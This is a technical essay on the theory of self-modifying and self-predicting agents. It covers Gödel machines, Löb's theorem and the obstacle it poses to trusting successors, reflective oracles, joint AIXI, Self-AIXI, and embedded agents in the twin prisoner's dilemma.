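Consistent axioms can be false, so a rewrite proved to be better may not earn more reward. In the four-cycle example, AIXI-tl takes the fatal action O at the start if its mixture favors the hypothesis that O is harmless by two to one. If a Gödel machine's environment axioms contain the same weights, it can prove that a solver that takes O at once has a higher expected total reward than one that waits until the last cycle. It then switches to that solver and takes the fatal action too.

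The theorem also applies only to rewrites that the machine makes. It still holds if the machine never proves a target theorem and so runs its initial solver for its whole lifetime, even if that solver does nothing.

Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine may be unable to prove that a useful rewrite is useful. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some of these may be statements about useful rewrites, and one can construct worlds in which no target theorem is provable. Rice's theorem says that no algorithm can decide a nontrivial question about behavior for every possible program. This worries him less, because a machine with a limited life deals with a limited number of events. He also says that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, humans can't do much either.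 But people often adopt improvements without proof because they work in tests.

Even when a proof exists, it may be hard to find, because it has to compare the rewrite with everything the unmodified machine might do later. In the example of A and B, whether the first version of A qualifies depends on how long the search for B would take. Schmidhuber points out that the proof has to show only which utility is higher, not the exact values. He also expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. For example, at 8:00 p.m. an agent with an empty fridge may be able to prove that it should leave for the supermarket before closing time at 8:30, without first working out the best route.

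### Löb's theorem

Most rewrites would leave the machine with a proof searcher, so their value depends on proofs that the new machine has yet to find. To rely on these proofs, the present machine has to reason that whatever the new machine proves is true. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem severely restricts this reasoning when both machines use the same formal system.

Let $T$ be a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and write $\Box A$ for the statement that $T$ proves $A$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove

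$$\Box A \rightarrow A$$

only if it can already prove $A$. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It seems harmless to add that if $T$ proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. But $T$ can prove this conditional statement only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

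1. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box A \rightarrow A$.
2. Add the axiom "$A$ is false" to $T$. The enlarged system can now prove that $T$ does not prove $A$.
3. If $T$ does not prove $A$, the new axiom doesn't contradict $T$. The enlarged system can follow this reasoning too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent.
5. So "$A$ is false" contradicts $T$, which means that $T$ proves $A$.

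*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may take some action only after establishing a sentence $A$. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved $A$. The machine can conclude that $A$ is provable but not that $A$ is true, so it has to get the proof and check every line, even though it can already conclude that the check will succeed. Its designers could also let it act on "$A$ is provable", but it still could not act if it could establish only that $A$ is either true or provable, without knowing which.

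### Trusting a successor

A machine deciding whether to create a successor can't check the successor's proofs, because they don't exist yet. If the successor is to be smarter, the machine can't predict its every action either, because a machine that could would already be as smart. It therefore has to reason about the successor more abstractly. A paper by Fallenstein and Soares, presented in MIRI's *New report* (2015), calls reasoning about smarter future versions Vingean reflection. The obvious abstract argument is that the successor's actions will be good because it will act only on proofs. This argument requires $\Box A \rightarrow A$, meaning that if $A$ is provable, then $A$ is true.

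*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the generations repeat like tiles. In the most straightforward formal version, such an agent can't justify building its successor, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

The system can't be repaired by simply adding an axiom that everything it proves is true, including what it proves with this axiom. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that such an axiom makes the system inconsistent, and gives an example of the resulting mistakes. An agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again is fine. It concludes that someone will press the button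 either way, so it may wait. Each later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

If the agent uses only ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it can't prove that waiting is safe, so it takes its default action and presses the button. The same obstacle prevents both safe rewrites and procrastination, so any remedy must allow the rewrites but not the procrastination.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle affects Gödel machines in two ways. First, a Gödel machine can't prove that a new Gödel machine with the same axioms is consistent. It could switch to one with weaker axioms, but each such rewrite would reduce what it could prove. Second, the machine can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they weren't, the unmodified machine could prove anything and might happen to adopt an optimal program. They conclude that the machine can't prove that any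 switch is strictly better than leaving $p$ alone.

This conclusion is too broad because it does not hold in the lever world. Switching at once earns the maximum reward from then on. Leaving $p$ alone loses at least a moment of lever-pressing, even if $p$ adopts a perfect program next. The machine can therefore prove that switching is strictly better without assuming that its axioms are consistent.

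The objection is stronger against rewrites that keep the proof search. Finding proofs sooner is useful only if they lead to good switches, and a machine with inconsistent axioms couldn't count on that. This applies even to doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which Schmidhuber suggests may be easy to justify. A limited lifetime helps somewhat, because the machine will only encounter proofs up to a certain length. It could in principle verify that none of these leads to a contradiction, though the verification might use up its lifetime. However, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

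### Partial remedies and their costs

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can then approve a successor that uses $T_6$, and so on. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the agent reaches $T_0$ after seven rewrites and can't justify another in this way.

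Fallenstein also found an infinite sequence of systems in which each trusts the next, so the rewrites never have to stop. Each system trusts the next only on statements that a computer could check case by case, such as that, for every $n$, the AI does not destroy the world in the first $n$ steps. Comparisons of total reward can take this form if utilities are computable and the agent discounts the future. A computer can add up the rewards to any given step, and discounting limits how much later steps can contribute.

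*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a rule of the form "if $A$ is provable, then $A$" in the theorem prover HOL4. To use the rule, users must assume as an axiom that there is a large cardinal, a kind of infinite set that standard set theory can't prove to exist.

Weaver proposes that a machine should act on sentences that are assertible, which roughly means that they have a perfect rational justification. His system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and so is its own consistency. To avoid contradictions, it doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. It also can't in general infer $A$ from "$A$ is assertible", so a machine built this way would have to act on something weaker than truth. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief also become inconsistent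 when agents can form self-referential sentences, and offers two alternatives that avoid the obstacle.

Agents that reason with probabilities may not need this kind of remedy. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to such agents. Armstrong did not show that they would preserve their properties from one generation to the next, and *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, is still subject to another problem of self-reference, the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form.

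The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) is a system of coding agents that modify their own code. It replaces proof with empirical tests, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes, so it has no such optimality theorem.

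## AIXI variants that predict their own actions

Several variants of AIXI learn to predict the agent's own behavior from experience, as AIXI learns to predict its percepts, whereas a Gödel machine can rely only on what it can prove about a successor. AIXI's mixture ξ covers only percepts, but a mixture that also covers actions can represent worlds in which the agent's program breaks down or a second copy of the agent is running elsewhere.

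### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. It treats the history as one sequence, $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots$, where $a$ stands for actions and $e$ for percepts. Its mixture $\xi_U$ is a weighted sum of hypotheses about the whole sequence, each of which a program can approximate from below. To predict the next percept after history $h$, the agent adds the action $a$ that it is considering and computes

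$$\xi_U(e \mid h a) = \frac{\xi_U(h a e)}{\xi_U(h a)}$$

It then applies AIXI's action rule with these probabilities in place of those from ξ.

When the agent conditions on an action, it treats the action as evidence and shifts weight toward the hypotheses that gave that action a higher probability. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent takes action A 90 percent of the time and every action gives a reward of 10. Under the second, the agent takes A 10 percent of the time and every action gives a reward of 0.

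| Action considered | Weight on the rich world | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 9 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 |

The choice of action doesn't change the payment in either world, so AIXI would value both actions at 5. Joint AIXI takes A because taking A is evidence that it is in the rich world. This reasoning is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects.

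Joint AIXI predicts its own actions, but its planner ignores these predictions and still takes a maximum over every later action. This can make it more reckless than AIXI. In the four-cycle example, action O gives a reward of 0.9 but may install an idle program, while W gives 0.5 and is safe. AIXI takes W first if it assigns probability 1/2 to the fatal hypothesis, which says that O installs the idle program. Suppose joint AIXI's version of this hypothesis also predicts that the agent will idle after O. When the planner considers taking O a second time, that action contradicts the fatal hypothesis and removes its weight. The planner therefore expects 0.9 in all four cycles, a total of 3.6, however likely the fatal hypothesis was at the start. Joint AIXI takes O, and if the fatal hypothesis is true, it receives a total of only 0.9 because the idle program earns no further reward.

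### A world that copies each action

Having to predict actions can also make an agent worse at predicting percepts. One example is a world with two actions, 0 and 1, where the percept is just a reward equal to the action. AIXI learns this world whatever actions it takes, but Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI's mixture may never learn it. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability the mixture gives to the correct percept is below 1 by at least a fixed margin infinitely often. They adapted the proof from a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about predicting selected bits of a sequence.

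If the mixture's probability for the correct percept drops to 0.9 in 100 different cycles, it gives the whole run of correct percepts a probability of at most 0.00003. With infinitely many such cycles, that probability approaches zero, whereas AIXI's mixture always gives the same run at least a fixed positive probability.

Normalisation fixes this by rescaling the probabilities of the next symbol in $\xi_U$ so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled mixture learns every deterministic computable environment that keeps producing percepts, meaning that the probability it assigns to the correct percept tends to 1 for any sequence of actions.

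Together, the two theorems show that the fault in the copying world is missing probability, the share that the mixture assigns to no percept at all. After rescaling, the correct percept's probability tends to 1, so the wrong percept's becomes negligible by comparison. In a bad cycle, the mixture might give 0.9 to the correct percept, 0.0001 to the wrong one and 0.0999 to no percept. If we read missing probability as a chance of death, as Martin and colleagues do, joint AIXI's mixture captures the rule of this world but keeps assigning a non-negligible probability to the agent's death.

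The bad sequences are not computable, and Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose them. They assume the worst case because they found no useful guarantee about the actions joint AIXI would take, but its policy may never produce such a sequence. In the copying world, for example, the best policy always takes action 1, and any good predictor can learn an endless run of ones. Wyeth and Hutter therefore leave open whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

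The positive theorem does not bound the speed of learning, whereas AIXI's total prediction error has a finite bound. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the theorem extends to environments with random percepts, but they have not ruled it out. They also mention an alternative mixture that first turns every hypothesis into an environment and then updates its weight only on percepts. This mixture gives each sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it, so it does learn the copying world.

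### The grain-of-truth condition

AIXI's predictions converge if the true environment is in its mixture. For an agent that also predicts its own actions, the mixture has to contain the whole process that generates the history, including the agent itself. Joint AIXI does not meet this condition because its mixture contains only hypotheses that a program can approximate from below, and no program can approximate Joint AIXI's policy in this way.

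Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Beliefs that meet this condition are hard to find. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the class of strategies players consider possible must also contain the best strategies for players with beliefs over that class.

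A class with one strategy per player works if those strategies are already best responses to each other, but then the players have nothing to learn. Larger classes lead to the circularity that Meulemans and colleagues describe. Suppose player 1's best strategy is missing from the class that player 2 considers. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs and therefore player 2's best strategy, which may now be missing from player 1's class. Adding that strategy changes player 1's best strategy, and so on. Several proofs published after 1993 show that seemingly reasonable classes cannot satisfy the condition.

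### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a solution in 2015, called a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever halt. An ordinary oracle can't answer questions about programs that consult it, but a reflective oracle can. It answers questions of the form "Does machine $T$ output 1 with probability greater than $q$?", where $T$ may consult the same oracle. The answer is yes if the probability is greater than $q$ and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

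The last rule prevents paradoxes. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the rule allows random answers.

Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose mixture contains environments that can consult a reflective oracle. The agent can run on a machine with the same oracle, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain reflective AIXIs. The grain-of-truth condition therefore holds, and the agent's actions no longer have to be treated as an adversary's choices. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness.

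Reflective AIXI is also easier to approximate than AIXI. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means that a program's successive guesses about their answers converge. Reflective AIXI can therefore be approximated by an algorithm that can be stopped at any time and gives better answers in the long run, but there is no way to tell how close the current answer is.

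In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues extended the 2016 work and filled a gap in it. The earlier work had proved its convergence results for agents that use Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random according to its weight and acting as if it were true. Kalai and Lehrer's problem concerned players who maximise expected reward over all their hypotheses. The 2025 paper constructs a class that also works for these players. If they know the rules of a repeated game, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. When the rules are unknown, the result still requires Thompson sampling.

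These theorems compare strategies, not code, so they do not help reflective AIXI in the Precommitment game, where Omega responds to the code.

### Self-AIXI

Joint AIXI and reflective AIXI both plan by searching through all their possible futures. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), replaced most of this search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has the usual mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture ζ over policies, which is its model of itself. After history $h$, it takes the action

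$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected reward if the agent takes $a$ now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. The agent optimizes only its next action.

Self-AIXI can in effect plan more than one step ahead, even though it optimizes only its next action. Each action it chooses is at least as good as the one ζ predicted, and the agent then updates ζ on that action. Once ζ's forecasts include this one-step improvement, choosing the best next action using them amounts to planning two steps ahead, and the process can continue. Catt and colleagues compared rough, computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two.

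Using the self-model also changes how the agent values a rewrite. In the four-cycle example, suppose ζ assigns probability 1/2 to the agent idling for good after O, and otherwise predicts that it will take W in each remaining cycle. O is then worth 0.9 + 1/2 × 1.5 = 1.65, while taking W in every cycle is worth 2. Self-AIXI takes W because the value of O accounts for the predicted idling. In Everitt et al.'s terms, this is close to a realistic value. But ζ has to predict the idling before the agent has ever tried O, so the decision still depends on the initial weights.

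#### The conditions for matching AIXI

Catt et al. proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two main conditions. One is the grain of truth condition, which here requires Self-AIXI's own policy to belong to the class that ζ covers. They left open which interesting classes satisfy this condition. In 2025, Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. each used reflective oracles to construct such a class.

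The other condition, "sensible off-policy", concerns actions that the agent would not normally take. The gap is the difference between the best possible value and the value of behaving as the agent does. The expected gap after the least favorable next action must be less than $1/\gamma$ times the expected gap after the agent's usual action, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is about 1.11 times.

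The proof uses this condition to keep small errors from growing. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and the agent falls short of the best single-step improvement by less than 0.01 on average. With a factor of 1.05, its expected gap is less than 0.01/(1 − 0.9 × 1.05), or about 0.18. As the factor approaches 1.11, the bound grows without limit.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues report that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures, which include every hypothesis that a program can approximate and give simpler ones more weight. This is a serious problem for the theorem, because such mixtures would make the agent universal. Meulemans and colleagues remove the need for the condition by letting the agent plan further ahead as time passes.

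Even where the theorem applies, it assumes that Self-AIXI chooses the action in every cycle. Its guarantee no longer holds once the agent's program is replaced, even if the self-model predicted the replacement.

### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI keeps separate beliefs about its policy, which it learns from its actions, and its environment, which it learns from its percepts. Meulemans and colleagues combine these beliefs in a mixture ρ over universes, where a universe λ is a rule that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. After each action and percept, the agent uses both to update the weight of every universe.

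Joint AIXI works the same way, using one particular mixture. The 2025 framework allows any countable class of universes. If the true universe is in the class, the agent's predictions of its own actions and its percepts both converge to the true probabilities. This result covers worlds with other learning agents, including agents that model this one.

The true universe that the agent has to learn to predict depends on the agent itself, because changing its initial weights changes its policy and therefore that universe. Meulemans and colleagues adapt reflective oracles to satisfy the condition for a class that includes all computable universes. They also prove that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor whose hypotheses may include programs that use the same predictor.

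#### Why beliefs about oneself can improve predictions of others

Several copies of one AI system may run in the same world, and separate designers may solve a problem in the same way. Meulemans and colleagues call such resemblances functional similarities. They measure the similarity between an agent's policy π and its environment ν by

$$S = \log \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

where $w(\lambda)$ is the weight of the universe that combines them, and $w(\pi)$ and $w(\nu)$ are the total weights of all universes with that policy or that environment. $S$ is zero if the policy carries no information about the environment.

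A simplicity prior tends to favor similar agents. If describing one agent takes 100 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 200, but describing an agent and its copy takes little more than 100. Since the total prediction error is at most $-\log w(\lambda)$, this limit falls by nearly 100 bits when the other agent really is a copy. It is only an upper limit, though, and Meulemans and colleagues give cases in which the agents are very similar but the predictions are no better. They also prove that the agent's predictions can't be worse on average, if the average is weighted by the agent's own prior.

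If $S$ is zero for every universe, the embedded agent makes the same choices as a dualist agent. Any difference in their behavior therefore comes from beliefs that link the policy to the rest of the world.

Such beliefs do not help the agent in the Precommitment game. At first, it might treat making the same moves as the winner as evidence that its registers contain the winner's code. Omega's refusal would then refute this, leaving the agent with its $1.

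### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The links matter most in games between similar agents. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 for each | 0 for the agent, 3 for the opponent |
| Agent defects | 3 for the agent, 0 for the opponent | 1 for each |

Defecting earns one unit more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, so a causal reasoner defects, and two copies of it earn 1 each. An evidential reasoner expects its copy to make the same choice, so it compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates.

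Meulemans and colleagues show how agents could come to cooperate without being told that they are copies. Two identical agents play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to its opponent being a copy, and 1 − α to the opponent's policy being an independent draw from the same pool as its own.

Let $P$ be the agent's current belief that the opponent is a copy, and $c$ the chance that an independent opponent cooperates in this round. The expected rewards are

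$$\text{cooperate: } 2P + 2(1-P)c, \qquad \text{defect: } 1 + 2(1-P)c$$

The agent should therefore cooperate once $P$ exceeds 1/2. Every round in which the two make the same move raises $P$, because a copy always matches and an independent opponent might not. After a number of matching rounds,

$$P = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)m}$$

where $m$ is the chance that a policy from the pool would have made all those moves. With α = 0.2 and some invented values for $m$, the agents behave like this:

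| Rounds of mutual defection so far | $m$ | Belief in a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 45% | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 56% | Cooperate |

From then on both cooperate, and their belief continues to match what happens. If the pool contains so many permanent defectors that $m$ never falls below 0.3, the belief never exceeds 45 percent and the same agents defect forever. Their initial weights determine whether they end up cooperating or defecting. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior justifies a large α, since a universe with two copies needs a description only about half as long.

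#### What the equilibrium guarantees

Their general result is that, in repeated games where every player sees all moves and knows its own rewards, play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then the best one according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything that happens. The proof requires the grain of truth and a positive probability for every action. Without the second requirement, predicting what follows an action that the agent is certain not to take would involve dividing by zero.

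An agent's choice can depend heavily on its beliefs about actions it doesn't take. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.99 to mutual cooperation and 0.01 to mutual defection. It then expects its opponent to defect if it defects, so cooperating is best. If it instead gives the 0.01 to the outcome where it alone defects, it expects a payoff of 3 from defecting. Both conclusions hold however small the 0.01 becomes, as long as it stays above zero. An agent that always cooperates never finds out which belief was right.

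This weakness is more serious in more general worlds, where agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic policies is an equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. For example, an agent that always idles is in equilibrium if it believes that doing anything else would end all reward. Leike and Hutter had already used beliefs of this kind to make AIXI follow almost any policy. Convergence to such an equilibrium therefore guarantees that the agent accurately predicts what it will actually see, but not that it earns a high reward.

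In these worlds, a dualist agent can also cooperate with its copy, under the same condition as an embedded agent, if it gives weight α to an environment that copies its action. This belief is causally wrong, because the opponent is a separate player that chooses at the same time. The embedded agent cooperates because it correctly believes that its opponent is a copy, and I think this better justification is most of what the framework adds to the case.

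### Why a time limit is hard to add

None of the self-predicting agents has a theorem like AIXI-tl's, which sets explicit limits on computation time and program length. Approximations to a reflective oracle converge eventually, but with no bound on how long they take. Self-AIXI is as uncomputable as AIXI if its mixtures are universal.

The grain of truth requirement makes it difficult to limit these agents' computation. Suppose an agent considers all policies that compute for at most $t$ steps per cycle and runs each one to make its predictions. The agent needs more than $t$ steps to do this, so its own policy is not obviously in the class. AIXI-tl has this problem in an extreme form, because it runs every admitted candidate. Raising $t$ doesn't help, since the agent's own running time rises with it. A shortcut that avoids running each policy separately might help, and Catt and colleagues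 note that such shortcuts exist for some mixtures.

They also point out that one can easily put a mixture into its own class by adding it with some weight and scaling down the rest. The enlarged mixture makes the same predictions as before. This doesn't work as easily for the agent's policy, because adding the policy to the class changes the self-model ζ, which may change the policy and bring back the circularity from game theory.

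Joint AIXI raises a further problem for Hutter's method of proof. Hutter could leave out the division by the total weight of the remaining environments because that weight is the same for every candidate. In joint AIXI, the corresponding divisor is the probability of the history together with the action, which differs between actions, so the agent can't leave it out. When a program can approximate two numbers only from below, their ratio may be a number that no program can approximate from below. Candidates' claims would need a different justification.

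Unlimited computation also removes the usual reason for an agent to improve itself. In these models, reflective AIXI selects its best action without delay, so it would gain nothing from a faster version of its program. A real machine could gain a great deal from such a rewrite and might then use its greater speed to find the next one. Wyeth and Hutter call unbounded computation the main limitation of reflective AIXI, and a serious one. They consider how the agent would treat this kind of recursive self-improvement an open research question.
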